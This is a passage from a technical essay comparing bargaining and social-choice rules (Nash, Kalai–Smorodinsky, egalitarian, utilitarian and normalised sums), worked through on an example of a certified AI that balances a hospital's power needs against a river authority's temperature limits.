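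On the grid, the average ratio is (10/6 + 0)/2, or about 0.83, for P and (0 + 5/3.5)/2, or about 0.71, for R. Checking the corners is enough, because a lottery's ratio is the average of the ratios of its policies. An auditor can use this test to confirm a proposed solution without trusting the software that found it. The auditor fixes $x$ and looks for the alternative with the largest sum of ratios, which is an ordinary single-objective problem. If that sum is no more than $n$, the proposed solution is correct.

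It follows that each party gets at least $1/n$ of the largest gain it could have without leaving anyone worse off than at disagreement. In the alternative that gives a party this largest gain, all the ratios are at least zero and add up to at most $n$, so the party's own ratio is at most $n$. The hospital could gain at most 10 points, so it is guaranteed 5 and gets 6. The river authority could gain at most 5, so it is guaranteed 2.5 and gets 3.5. With two parties, this guarantee rules out policies like P that leave one of them with nothing, but with a million parties it guarantees each of them very little.

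A *random dictator*, a procedure that draws one party at random and lets it choose, would also give the parties the guaranteed 5 and 2.5 on average. De Clippel proves that the Nash solution gives every party at least as much as a random dictator would, provided the frontier has no flat stretch or corner where one party could gain without the other losing. The result can fail without that condition. If the feasible set has corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), the Nash solution is (1, 1), but a random dictator would give the first party 1.5 on average, because the second party's favourite outcome also gives the first party 1. The first party's gain of 1 under the Nash solution is still half of its maximum, so the $1/n$ guarantee holds.

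The $1/n$ guarantee depends on lotteries. Without Q, the Nash solution is an even coin toss between P and R. If the parties can't use lotteries either, P and R tie with a product of zero, and choosing either one leaves one party with nothing.

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, objects to the coin toss. If an arbitrator ranks lotteries by their average utility, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require, a toss between P and R can't be better than both. Nash's rule ranks it above both, so the group's choice violates axioms that each member is supposed to satisfy. Some economists and philosophers had already noticed this conflict, and some concluded that the group should give up the axioms because it is fair to give both parties an equal chance before the draw. Peitler replies that people may value the fairness of a public toss, but that this value belongs in their utilities. Even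 so, it is hard to see why the river authority should accept having no chance just so that the group's preferences satisfy the axioms. The dispute has no practical effect on the full grid, because Q is a single policy.

### Attitudes to risk

When the parties bargain over outcomes that involve no risk, Nash's rule favours the party that minds risk less. Suppose the AI can hold the river's summer peak at any temperature from 24 °C to 32 °C, and a warmer river means more power for the hospital. If the parties fail to agree, the river reaches 32 °C and the hospital gets no extra power. Let the hospital's gain be $t$, which rises from 0 at 24 °C to 1 at 32 °C. If the river authority is indifferent to risk, its gain is $1 - t$. The product of the two gains is largest at $t = 1/2$, which is 28 °C.

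If the river authority is risk-averse, with a gain of $\sqrt{1-t}$, it values 28 °C at about 0.71, close to the 0.7 that B gave when asked to compare 28 °C with a gamble. The product $t\sqrt{1-t}$ is largest at $t = 2/3$, which is about 29.3 °C. The river would be more than a degree warmer, even though the fish could tolerate no more heat than before.

Nash's rule responds to percentage changes in the gains. Going from 28 °C to 29 °C raises the hospital's gain by 25%. It lowers a risk-neutral river authority's gain by 25%, but a risk-averse one's by only about 13%. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that when two parties bargain over riskless outcomes, one benefits if the other becomes more risk-averse.

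The effect can reverse when an agreement may leave a party worse off than if the talks had failed. Roth and Rothblum (1982) explain in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* that a more risk-averse party then needs better terms to make the risk worth taking. A policy that usually cools the river but occasionally makes it hotter than it would have been without the AI could be such an agreement.

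None of this affects requirements that either hold or fail, so Q remains the solution on the grid. With graded requirements, parties have a reason to understate their risk aversion when outcomes are nearly certain and to overstate it when an agreement could backfire. A verifier can check how hot the river gets but not how risk-averse a river authority is. This is a good reason to use hold-or-fail requirements wherever they describe what a party wants reasonably well.

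### Alternating offers

Nash's axioms describe the result of bargaining but not the process. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which two parties take turns making offers until one accepts. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that games of this type lead to the Nash solution when the parties are under very little pressure to settle.

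In one version, each rejected offer carries a small probability $q$ that the talks collapse and both parties gain nothing. In equilibrium each party offers the other just enough to make accepting as good as refusing and making the next offer. Let $(a, b)$ be the gains under A's offer and $(a', b')$ those under B's. Then

$$b = (1-q)\,b', \qquad a' = (1-q)\,a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a\,b = a'\,b' .$$

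The two offers have the same product of gains and lie on either side of the point where the product is largest. As $q$ shrinks, both offers move toward that point. On the grid with $q = 0.1$, the hospital offers (6.32, 3.22) and the river authority offers (5.69, 3.58). With $q = 0.01$, the offers are (6.03, 3.47) and (5.97, 3.51), both very close to Q.

In the other version, the parties settle because they are impatient, and the more impatient party gets less. Suppose the prize loses 1% of its value to the first party with each round of delay, and 2% to the second. According to a formula in the lecture notes for MIT's *6.972* (2005), a game theory course, the first party then gets about 67% if it makes the opening offer. This is close to a weighted Nash solution with weights of two thirds and one third.

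Binmore and colleagues advise matching the utilities and the disagreement point to whatever pushes the parties to settle. If the pressure comes from the risk that talks collapse, the disagreement point is what the parties get after a collapse, and if it comes from delay, it is what they get while still arguing. For the grid, both outcomes may be the world without the AI.

This work helps predict what two well-informed negotiators would agree on. It is weaker as an argument for what an AI should do, since urgently needing an agreement doesn't make a hospital operator less deserving of protection. The equal weights in Nash's rule need a separate justification, such as the parties' equal standing.

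### Options that nobody chooses

Critics have focused on the independence axiom. Suppose the verifier withdraws R's certificate, so that the river authority can now gain at most 3.5 points. Q remains the solution under the axiom. But the river authority, which was giving up 1.5 of a possible 5 points, now gives up nothing, while the hospital still gives up 4 of a possible 10. The hospital could reasonably argue that the compromise should move towards P.

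Luce and Raiffa raised this objection in the 1950s, and *Reconsidering Conflict and Cooperation* gives a numerical example. The Nash solution is (5, 50), and the second party could have received up to 100. Removing every outcome that gives that party more than 50 leaves the solution unchanged, even though 50 is now the most it can get. Nakada and Nakamura quote the economist William Thomson's question about a party that loses options in this way: "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?"

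Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, finds a related weakness. The same axioms give a different answer if the parties measure what each sacrifices from its best possible outcome instead of what each gains from disagreement. He restricts the independence axiom so that the two measures no longer conflict, which leaves a range of acceptable outcomes. On the grid, this range starts at Q and extends only a short way towards P.

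Nash defended the axiom by arguing that parties who had already accepted Q as fair should be willing to promise not to pursue some of the other outcomes. After the promise, they would face the smaller set with Q still in it. This argument works if Q is fair regardless of the other outcomes, but a critic can answer that Q was fair only because of what each party was giving up to get it.

Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, attributes the disagreement over independence of irrelevant alternatives to different views of what the rule is for. If the rule is meant to reflect bargaining power, it should respond when a party loses options. If society already has a welfare function that scores outcomes, this objection no longer applies, because removing lower-scoring outcomes can't change which outcome scores highest. However,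 scale invariance then becomes doubtful.

De Clippel derives Nash's rule by replacing the independence axiom with two conditions. Every party must do at least as well as under a random dictator, and the agreement must stay the same if the disagreement point moves part of the way towards it. For instance, parties who would agree on Q should still do so after learning that, if their talks fail, a regulator will impose Q with probability one half. De Clippel's proof covers two parties, and larger groups if the frontier is smooth. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) favours a different replacement, the economist Terje Lensberg's stability axiom, which requires that if some parties accept their shares and leave, those who remain have no reason to renegotiate theirs.

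Certified AI provides a practical argument for keeping the independence axiom. The feasible set depends partly on who paid for designs and proofs. The river authority could fund an extreme policy that raises its own probability to 0.97 and does nothing for the hospital, just to make Q look like a large concession. Nash's rule would still pick Q, since neither the new policy nor any lottery that includes it has a larger product. A rule that responds to each party's largest possible gain would reward the river authority for doing this.

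This resistance to decoys comes with another defect in Nash's rule, which is that a party can end up with less after new policies improve the options available to it. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky designed their rule in 1975 to prevent this, and gave up the independence axiom to do so.

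## Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, objected to Nash's rule with a pair of bargaining problems, which *Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution to Bargaining Problems* (2015) sets out. In both, each party can gain at most 1. The first frontier runs from (0, 1) through (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0), and the Nash solution is (0.75, 0.75). The second runs from (0, 1) through (1, 0.7) to (1, 0). Whatever the first party gets, the second party can now have at least as much as before. For instance, if the first party takes 0.75, the second can have 0.775 instead of 0.75. But the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), so the second party's gain falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

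Better verification tools can enlarge a feasible set in this way. Suppose that next year's verifier certifies a fourth policy for the grid, W, which the engineers designed long ago but could prove nothing about. W gives the hospital its full 10 points and the river authority 3. A lottery that draws W with probability 0.6 and R otherwise gives gains of 6 and 3.8, which beats Q. For any given gain to the hospital, the river authority can now do at least as well as before. Yet Nash's rule picks W, which lowers the river authority's gain from 3.5 points to 3.

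One can defend this because Nash's rule compares gains in percentage terms, and the hospital's gain rises by 67% while the river authority's falls by 14%. But the modellers need the river authority's data to build the world model, and the authority has a reason not to help if it expects to lose from better proofs.

### Equal fractions of the largest possible gain

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule starts from the *ideal point*, which lists the largest gain each party could get if the others still did no worse than at disagreement. On the grid this is (10, 5), the hospital's gain at P and the river authority's at R. No policy reaches it. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* is the last feasible point on the straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point. At every point on this line, both parties get the same fraction of their largest possible gains, so the rule makes that fraction as large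 as possible.

For the grid the line is $g_B = g_A/2$, and it meets the frontier between Q and P:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,g_A = \tfrac{7}{8}\,(10 - g_A), \qquad\text{so}\qquad g_A = \tfrac{70}{11} \approx 6.36, \quad g_B = \tfrac{35}{11} \approx 3.18 .$$

The AI runs P with probability 1/11 and Q otherwise, which gives each party about 64% of its largest gain. Q alone would give the hospital 60% and the river authority 70%.

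An engineer can find this point without drawing the frontier by using the threshold algorithm of Etessami and colleagues. The engineer scales each party's largest gain down to the same fraction and uses the algorithm to check whether the resulting thresholds are feasible. They are infeasible at 70% and feasible at 60%, and repeatedly halving the interval converges to 7/11. The thresholds are then about 0.914 for the hospital and 0.932 for the river authority. Both parties can see this as lowering their demands in proportion until a certified lottery could meet them.

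Howard Raiffa proposed the same point in 1953 as a way for an impartial arbitrator to settle two-party disputes. In their 1975 paper, Kalai and Smorodinsky supplied the axioms, keeping Pareto-optimality, symmetry and scale invariance and adding *individual monotonicity*. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, states this axiom as a requirement that a party not lose when the feasible set grows, provided the largest possible gains of the other parties stay the same. The new policy W meets this condition for the river authority, because the hospital could already gain 10 points at P. With W available, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is (7.14, 3.57), better for both parties than (6.36, 3.18).

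Demuynck (2026) proves in *Bargaining Solutions* that no other two-party rule has all four properties. On the grid, the first step is to divide A's gains by 10 and B's by 5, which moves the ideal point to (1, 1), P to (1, 0), R to (0, 1) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky point to (7/11, 7/11). The next step is to consider the smaller set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (7/11, 7/11) and (0, 1). This set is symmetric, so any symmetric, Pareto-optimal rule must pick (7/11, 7/11) from it.

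Restoring the rest of the original feasible set doesn't change either party's largest gain, so by monotonicity neither can end up with less than 7/11. Neither can end up with more, because the point is on the frontier and any extra for one party would push the other below 7/11. Undoing the rescaling gives (6.36, 3.18). The proof enlarges the set only while the ideal point stays fixed, so a weaker axiom that covers just those enlargements is enough, as Alvin Roth noted in 1979.

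Under this rule, a risk-averse party still gets a worse outcome, even when the outcomes involve no risk. In the river-temperature example, the hospital's gain was $t$ and a risk-averse river authority's was $\sqrt{1-t}$. Each can gain at most 1, so the rule sets $t = \sqrt{1-t}$, which gives $t \approx 0.62$ and a summer peak of about 28.9 °C. Nash's rule gave 29.3 °C. If the river authority is indifferent to risk, both rules give 28 °C.

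### What the ideal point lets in

A drawback of dropping Nash's independence axiom is that removing unchosen options can change the solution. Suppose somebody removes every option that gives the hospital more than 8 points. Both original solutions are still available, and Nash's rule stays at Q. But the ideal point falls to (8, 5), so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (5.71, 3.57), and the hospital loses about 0.65 points.

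Luce and Raiffa held that what negotiators could hope for affects what they settle for. Driesen (2016) takes up this view in *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions*. In his example, two parties can share 1 unit in any way, and they split it evenly. If the second party's share is then capped at half a unit, Driesen finds it plausible that this party will settle for less than half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives it a third of a unit.

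That claim is about negotiators and applies poorly to a verifier's list of certificates. A loose proof for P could certify a probability of 0.93 when the true figure is 0.95, which would lower the hospital's largest gain to 8 and again give the solution (5.71, 3.57). On this grid, the proof for the compromise, Q, matters most under Nash's rule. With the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the parties also need tight proofs for the two extreme policies, even though the AI would run one of them only one time in eleven and the other never.

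The cap that Dalrymple proposes on the AI's score can have the same effect. If the designers cap the hospital's score at 0.93, they also shift the compromise towards the river authority, probably without meaning to. They can avoid this by setting caps that shrink all the largest gains in the same proportion. The rule obeys a restricted version of the independence axiom, which the economist Juan Dubra introduced in 2001, so removing unchosen options in this way does not change the solution. For example, caps at 8 points for the hospital and 4 for the river authority leave the solution at (6.36, 3.18).

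Decoys, such as the river authority's extreme policy at 0.97, are harder to deal with. Adding that policy, at (0, 7), moves the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to (5.45, 3.82), so the river authority gains about 0.64 points and the hospital loses 0.91. The hospital can do the same, so both will probably spend money certifying policies that neither expects the other to accept.

The definition of the ideal point at least excludes one kind of decoy, policies that leave another party worse off than at disagreement. *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (Thomson, 2022) also describes a variant by Kalai and Robert Rosenthal that counts each party's best outcome anywhere in the feasible set. Suppose a reckless policy would give the hospital 12 points and take 5 from the river authority. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would not change, but the variant's solution would move to (6.77, 2.82), rewarding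 the hospital for a policy that overheats the river. Designers who adopt the rule should therefore keep the original definition.

### Equal gains

The decoy also shows that individual monotonicity protects a party only while the others' largest gains stay the same. Adding the river authority's extreme policy enlarges the feasible set, yet the hospital loses. The *egalitarian solution* does not have this limit. It is the best outcome at which all parties have equal gains, measured in a common unit. Kalai (1977) studied it in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* as one of a family of rules that keep the parties' gains in fixed proportions.

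If the common unit is a percentage point, the grid's solution lies where the line $g_A = g_B$ crosses the frontier between R and Q. There $5 - g_A/4 = g_A$, so both parties gain 4 points. To achieve this, the AI runs R with probability one third and Q with probability two thirds. A search over thresholds works here too, except that every party's threshold rises from the baseline by the same number of points.

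The egalitarian rule satisfies *strong monotonicity*: adding any options to the feasible set leaves no party worse off. Kıbrıs gives a short proof of uniqueness. It starts with the square with corners (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 4), which lies inside the grid's feasible set. The rule must pick (4, 4) from this square, by symmetry and because it never picks a point that both parties could improve on. When we restore the rest of the set, neither party can fall below 4, by strong monotonicity, and neither can rise above it, because (4, 4) is on the frontier. The proof requires only that shifting a party's zero makes no difference, and never stretches one party's scale relative to the other's.

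The three rules respond to the changes above as follows. Each entry gives the hospital's gain and then the river authority's.

| Available options | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q and R | (6, 3.5) | (6.36, 3.18) | (4, 4) |
| Nothing above 8 for the hospital | (6, 3.5) | (5.71, 3.57) | (4, 4) |
| New policy W at (10, 3) | (10, 3) | (7.14, 3.57) | (4.17, 4.17) |
| River authority's new policy at (0, 7) | (6, 3.5) | (5.45, 3.82) | (4.42, 4.42) |

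The last column never falls when options are added. This is valuable for a verification programme because no party ever has a reason to obstruct a proof. In an introduction to the field that *Bargaining Solutions* (2011) quotes, William Thomson writes that monotonicity axioms are "readily understood and endorsed by the man on the street". He is also wary of counting how many theorems lead to Nash's rule, because theorists like to simplify, often through independence and invariance axioms, and Nash's rule happens to satisfy many of those.

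Kalai's 1977 paper also has an axiom about timing, called "step-by-step negotiations". If the parties first agree on something from a smaller set of options, then bargain again from that agreement once the full set is available, they should end up where a single negotiation would have taken them. This matters here because certificates arrive one at a time. Suppose the verifier certifies P and R this year and Q next year, and this year's agreement serves as next year's disagreement point. The egalitarian rule gives (3.33, 3.33) and then (4, 4), the same as in a single negotiation. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash rules both start with an even toss between P and R, then reach (6.29, 3.25) and (6.07, 3.44) respectively. These differ only slightly from their single-negotiation results, but each party can still gain by hurrying one proof and delaying another.

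The egalitarian rule's choice depends on the common unit, whereas Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule pick the same policy whatever units the parties use. If A and B agreed that one point of river protection was worth two points of outage protection, the egalitarian rule would pick (6.36, 3.18), which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In general, the egalitarian rule gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution when each party's largest possible gain counts as one unit.

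Equal gains can also require one party to give up a lot when the other is hard to help. If the AI could do almost nothing for the river, so that R gave the river authority half a point and no compromise like Q existed, the egalitarian rule would give each party about 0.48 points, although the hospital could have 10. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would give the hospital 5 points and the river authority a quarter of a point. Choosing the egalitarian rule instead would therefore take about 4.5 points from the hospital, mostly at its patients' expense, and give the river authority only about a quarter of a point more.

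With two parties, the outcome of Nash's rule always lies between the egalitarian outcome and the one with the largest sum of gains, as Rachmilevitch (2015) notes in *Egalitarian–utilitarian bounds in Nash's bargaining problem*. On the grid, Q lies between the egalitarian outcome (4, 4) and P, which has the largest sum.

### Weak Pareto-optimality and its repair

The egalitarian rule can waste gains. Suppose no certified policy or lottery could give the hospital more than 3 points, with the rest of the grid unchanged. The rule would pick (3, 3), even though (3, 4.25) is feasible. The outcome (3, 3) is *weakly Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no feasible outcome is better for both parties. This is a lower standard than Pareto-optimality, which (3, 3) fails because (3, 4.25) is better for the river and no worse for the hospital. An AI following the egalitarian rule would therefore withhold 1.25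 points of protection from the river without benefiting anyone.

The usual repair is to compare outcomes *lexicographically*, the way a dictionary orders words. In the procedure Driesen describes, each outcome's gains are sorted from smallest to largest. The outcome with the larger smallest gain wins. If those tie, the second-smallest gains are compared, and so on. Both (3, 3) and (3, 4.25) have a smallest gain of 3, so (3, 4.25) wins because its second gain is larger.

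With this repair, however, the rule is no longer strongly monotonic. If the missing hospital policies later become available, the lexicographic rule moves from (3, 4.25) to (4, 4), so adding options makes the river authority lose 0.25 points. The plain egalitarian rule avoids this loss only because it never gave the river authority the extra 1.25 points.

### Three parties

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has this problem with three parties but not with two. Suppose a railway company, C, joins the hospital and the river authority, and each party's gain is measured as a fraction of its largest possible gain. There are two certified policies. One gives A and C their full gains and B nothing, for (1, 0, 1). The other gives B and C their full gains and A nothing, for (0, 1, 1). C gets its full gain either way because both policies provide the steady voltage it needs.

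The only real dispute is between A and B, and a fair coin toss between the two policies, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1), seems the obvious answer. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule instead selects (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), because the ideal point is (1, 1, 1) and the rule requires equal fractions for all three parties. To carry that out, the AI would have to make the railway's supply less reliable on purpose. If the parties can't discard gains like this, the only point with equal fractions that they can reach by mixing the two policies and the no-AI world is (0, 0, 0), so the rule selects having no AI at all.

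Roth (1979), in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, proved that with three or more parties, no rule is Pareto-optimal, symmetric and monotonic, even if monotonicity applies only when the ideal point stays fixed. His argument uses the railway's problem, where every Pareto-optimal outcome is a lottery between the two policies, so C gets 1. If the set grows to include every combination of gains in which no party gets more than 1 and the three gains add up to at most 2, it becomes symmetric, so each party must get 2/3. The ideal point is still (1, 1, 1) and every old option is still available, but C's gain has fallen from 1 to 2/3, which monotonicity forbids.

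The contradiction arises because the new options make it possible to trade C's gain for gains to A and B. In the smaller set, taking something from C could not have helped either of them. In the larger set it can, so a symmetric rule makes C give something up. The argument doesn't use scale invariance, so agreeing on a common unit doesn't help.

Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, repaired the rule by combining the two ideas in this section. His solution rescales every party's largest possible gain to 1 and then applies the lexicographic comparison to the rescaled gains. For the railway's problem, the engineers would raise everyone's fraction together until someone's can't go any higher, fix that party's share, and continue with the rest. A and B stop at one half and C continues to 1, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1).

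Imai proved that his solution is the only one that satisfies a modified list of axioms. It is Pareto-optimal, symmetric and scale-invariant, and removing unchosen options doesn't change the outcome as long as the ideal point stays the same. The last axiom, a narrower form of monotonicity, is the weak one. As Driesen states it, a party must not lose when the feasible set grows, provided the others can still reach only the same combinations of gains among themselves. Roth's enlargement fails that condition because it lets A and B have 1 each, which they couldn't before. The axiom therefore doesn't apply, and C drops to 2/3 under Imai's rule, as it would under Nash's.

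So with three or more parties, the monotonicity that made the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule attractive holds only in part. The plain egalitarian rule is still fully monotonic, since all three parties would go from 0.5 to 2/3, but it too would have degraded the railway's supply at the start. Withholding protection from someone when this helps nobody is hard to defend in a safety specification. Anyone who wants equal fractions among several parties should probably use Imai's version and accept that better tools will sometimes leave a party worse off.

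The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also has difficulty when a party settles early. Suppose one policy gives A and B everything and C nothing, and the other gives C everything and A and B nothing. The rule selects each policy with equal probability, so each party gets 1/2 in expectation. A accepts its half and leaves, and B and C reopen the talks. C can now get at most 1/2, because anything more would reduce A's share, while B could still get 1. Applying the rule again gives B 2/3 and C 1/3, so C has good reason to keep A in the talks.

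Driesen defends the rule with a weaker condition, which requires reopened talks to confirm the old agreement only if the remaining parties' largest gains have shrunk in the same proportion. Here C's has halved and B's hasn't changed, so he sees no inconsistency. From that condition and some standard axioms, he derives a family of weighted versions of Imai's solution. He notes that the argument assumes the rule describes real negotiations in which the parties' best hopes shape what they accept. That assumption doesn't hold when engineers apply the rule to certified policies. Nash's rule passes the stricter test in this example. It gives A and B 2/3 each and C 1/3, and if A leaves with its 2/3, applying the rule again to B and C changes nothing.

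## Utilitarian sums

The *utilitarian rule* chooses the outcome with the largest sum of utilities, measured in a common unit. On the grid, it gives the river authority none of its possible 5 points, while the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules give it between 3.18 and 4. If the unit is a percentage point, the gains add up to 10 at P, 9.5 at Q and 5 at R, so the AI runs P. Between Q and P, the hospital gains one point for every seven eighths of a point the river authority loses, so the sum keeps rising until the river authority's gain is zero.

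The disagreement point has no effect on this choice, because subtracting it lowers every outcome's total by the same amount. The rule would pick a policy that left the river authority worse off than without the AI if the hospital gained enough. For example, a policy that gave the hospital 12 points and took 1 from the river authority would beat P.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The main argument for sums is a theorem by Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Imagine a planner who ranks policies and lotteries on behalf of all the parties. Harsanyi assumes that each party's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the planner's ranking satisfies them too. He also assumes a Pareto condition: if every party is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner. It follows that the planner ranks everything by

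$$W = w_1 u_1 + w_2 u_2 + \cdots + w_n u_n + c,$$

where $u_i$ is party $i$'s utility, $w_i$ its weight, and $c$ a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. Mongin (1994) states the theorem in the same form. On these assumptions alone, some weights may be zero or negative. Harsanyi suggested adding a stronger condition, that the planner prefers one lottery to another whenever every party finds it at least as good and some party strictly prefers it. All the weights are then positive.

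Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs hardly any mathematics, and it carries over to the grid. Let the planner's score for the world without the AI be 0. Now compare two coin tosses. The first is between Q, at (6, 3.5), and no AI. The second is between (6, 0) and (0, 3.5), which the engineers can produce by running P with probability 0.6 or R with probability 0.7, and no AI otherwise. Both tosses give the hospital 3 points on average and the river authority 1.75. Each party is indifferent between them, so the planner has to be as well. Because the planner scores a lottery by averaging,

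$$\tfrac12 W(Q) = \tfrac12\,[0.6\,W(P)] + \tfrac12\,[0.7\,W(R)], \qquad\text{so}\qquad W(Q) = 0.6\,W(P) + 0.7\,W(R).$$

The same steps work for any other point, so the planner's score is always a weighted sum of the two gains. The weights depend on how the planner scores R relative to P, which the axioms don't determine. P is best if R scores less than four sevenths as much as P, and R is best if it scores more than twice as much. In between, when a point for the river authority counts for between 1.14 and 4 hospital points, the planner picks Q.

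So the theorem doesn't favor P. Counting a percentage point equally for both parties leads to P, but Harsanyi's axioms don't require this. For this reason, Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, start from the theorem and look for further axioms that fix the weights. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that serves many people, and concludes that any term for equality in the AI's utility function should be dropped if it conflicts with the axioms. A planner who finds P unfair can accept this conclusion and still choose Q by giving the river authority a larger weight.

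Some philosophers reject one of the premises. In the coin toss between Q and no AI, the two parties are helped together or not at all, whereas in the other toss, at most one of them is helped. A planner who dislikes unequal results might prefer the first toss even though each party is indifferent between the two. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several authors who would therefore apply the Pareto condition only to outcomes without uncertainty. Other philosophers deny that a group's ranking must satisfy the independence axiom, which is the dispute behind Peitler's objection to Nash's coin toss.

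The proof also requires the parties to agree on the probabilities. If they don't, a planner with its own probabilities and utilities cannot always respect the Pareto condition, according to Peitler and Schlag, who credit the result to the economist Philippe Mongin. In the designs for certified AI, the world model supplies common probabilities. But if the hospital and the river authority each trust a different model of the weather, Harsanyi's argument no longer supports maximising a sum.

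The economist Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem may not measure well-being. They come from choices between gambles, so their sum measures total well-being only if utility rises in proportion to well-being. In the river-temperature example, the hospital's gain was $t$ and a risk-averse river authority's was $\sqrt{1-t}$. Their sum is largest at $t = 3/4$, a summer peak of 30 °C, warmer than under Nash's rule (29.3 °C) or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule (28.9 °C). The square root describes the river authority's attitude to gambles and may be a very poor guide to how much the fish suffer. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point but think the theorem still matters, because it links the right attitude to risk with the right attitude to inequality. If it is good for a person to be cautious with their own well-being, the sum of utilities gives extra weight to people who are badly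 off.

### Agreeing before or after the weather is known

Another advantage of sums over the other rules concerns timing. Suppose next summer is equally likely to be cool or hot. In a cool summer, the gains $x$ for the hospital and $y$ for the river authority can be anything up to the line $x + y = 1$. In a hot summer the line is $3x + y = 3$, so each point the hospital gains along it reduces the river authority's gain by three.

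If the parties wait for the forecast and then apply Nash's rule, they settle on (0.5, 0.5) in a cool summer and (0.5, 1.5) in a hot one, which averages to (0.5, 1.0). If they instead bargain before the forecast over their average gains, they can agree that the hospital gets everything in a cool summer and the river authority everything in a hot one. These outcomes, (1, 0) and (0, 3), average to (0.5, 1.5), which is the Nash solution of the combined problem. Compared with waiting, the river authority's average gain rises by half a point and the hospital's is unchanged.

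Waiting also leaves both parties worse off under the other two rules. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives (0.5, 1.0) on average if the parties wait and (0.6, 1.2) if they agree beforehand. For the egalitarian rule, the figures are (0.625, 0.625) and (0.75, 0.75).

A sum with fixed weights avoids this loss. The weighted total for the year is the average of the totals for the two kinds of summer, and the parties can choose separately for each kind, so maximising each total also maximises the average. If a hospital point counts for two river points, the rule picks (1, 0) in a cool summer and (0, 3) in a hot one, whether the parties decide early or late. Any hospital weight between 1 and 3 river points gives the same result.

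*Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (Myerson, 1981) proves a converse. A Pareto-optimal rule must be utilitarian if it always gives the same result before and after the uncertainty resolves, which Myerson calls a linearity condition. His second theorem uses a weaker condition, roughly that no party should lose by deciding early. Only utilitarian and egalitarian rules satisfy this condition together with Pareto-optimality and Nash's independence axiom. The egalitarian figures above satisfy the weaker condition, since both parties do better by agreeing early, but they fail the linearity condition.

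Engineers will probably write a large specification in pieces, such as separate requirements for heatwaves, winter storms and ordinary weeks. If the parties bargain over each piece separately and compromise equally on each, they miss trades between pieces, in which each party concedes where it loses least. To capture those trades, they can bargain over the whole specification at once, or agree on one exchange rate between their gains and let a separate team maximise the weighted sum for each piece. They can also combine the two approaches by using a rough negotiation over the whole, for instance by Nash's rule, to set the rate for the teams. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, by Johannes Treutlein, proves that when each party controls part of the outcome, the combined result is Pareto-optimal if they all use the same positive weights, but not if their weights differ and the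 frontiers are smooth.

An exchange rate doesn't break ties, so the teams still have to coordinate where a frontier has a straight stretch whose slope matches that rate. The larger difficulty is making the agreement hold once the weather is known, because in a cool summer the river authority gets nothing and will want to reopen the talks.

### Normalised sums

The choice of P depends on counting one percentage point the same for both parties. *Normalised* sums instead use a unit calculated from each party's own preferences. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, scale each party's utility so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1, then add the scores. They derive the rule from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. On the grid, P scores 1 + 0 = 1, R scores 0 + 1 = 1, and Q scores 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, so the rule picks Q. Karni and Weymark derive the same rule from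 Harsanyi's axioms by adding an impartiality condition for cases where two parties have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent.

Peitler uses the bargaining version, in which the disagreement point scores 0, and derives it from the two requirements that randomising between policies should never make the group strictly better off and never make it strictly worse off. A normalised sum meets both, because a lottery's total is the average of the totals of its policies. As evidence that the sum resembles what arbitrators do, Peitler cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5% of cases.

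Peitler also describes a procedure for reaching this result when an outsider can't check the parties' utilities. Each party proposes a policy and states what fraction of its largest gain every party would get from it. If the proposals differ, the one with the highest stated total goes to a vote, and each party in turn may accept the policy or take the stated fraction instead. Suppose the hospital proposes P and claims that it is worth 1 to the hospital and 0.4 to the river authority, for a total of 1.4. If P is really worth nothing to the river authority, it refuses P and takes the 0.4, and the hospital gains nothing. In equilibrium, everyone proposes the policy with the highest true total.

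When no good compromise exists, a small change in points can decide the outcome under range normalisation. Without Q, P and R tie at 1, and the rule allows a coin toss between them. But if P gave the river authority 0.05 points, P's score would be 1.01, and the rule would choose P outright. With three parties, the rule can also leave someone with nothing. In the earlier example where one policy gave A and B everything and the other gave C everything, the first policy scores 2 and the second scores 1, so C gets nothing.

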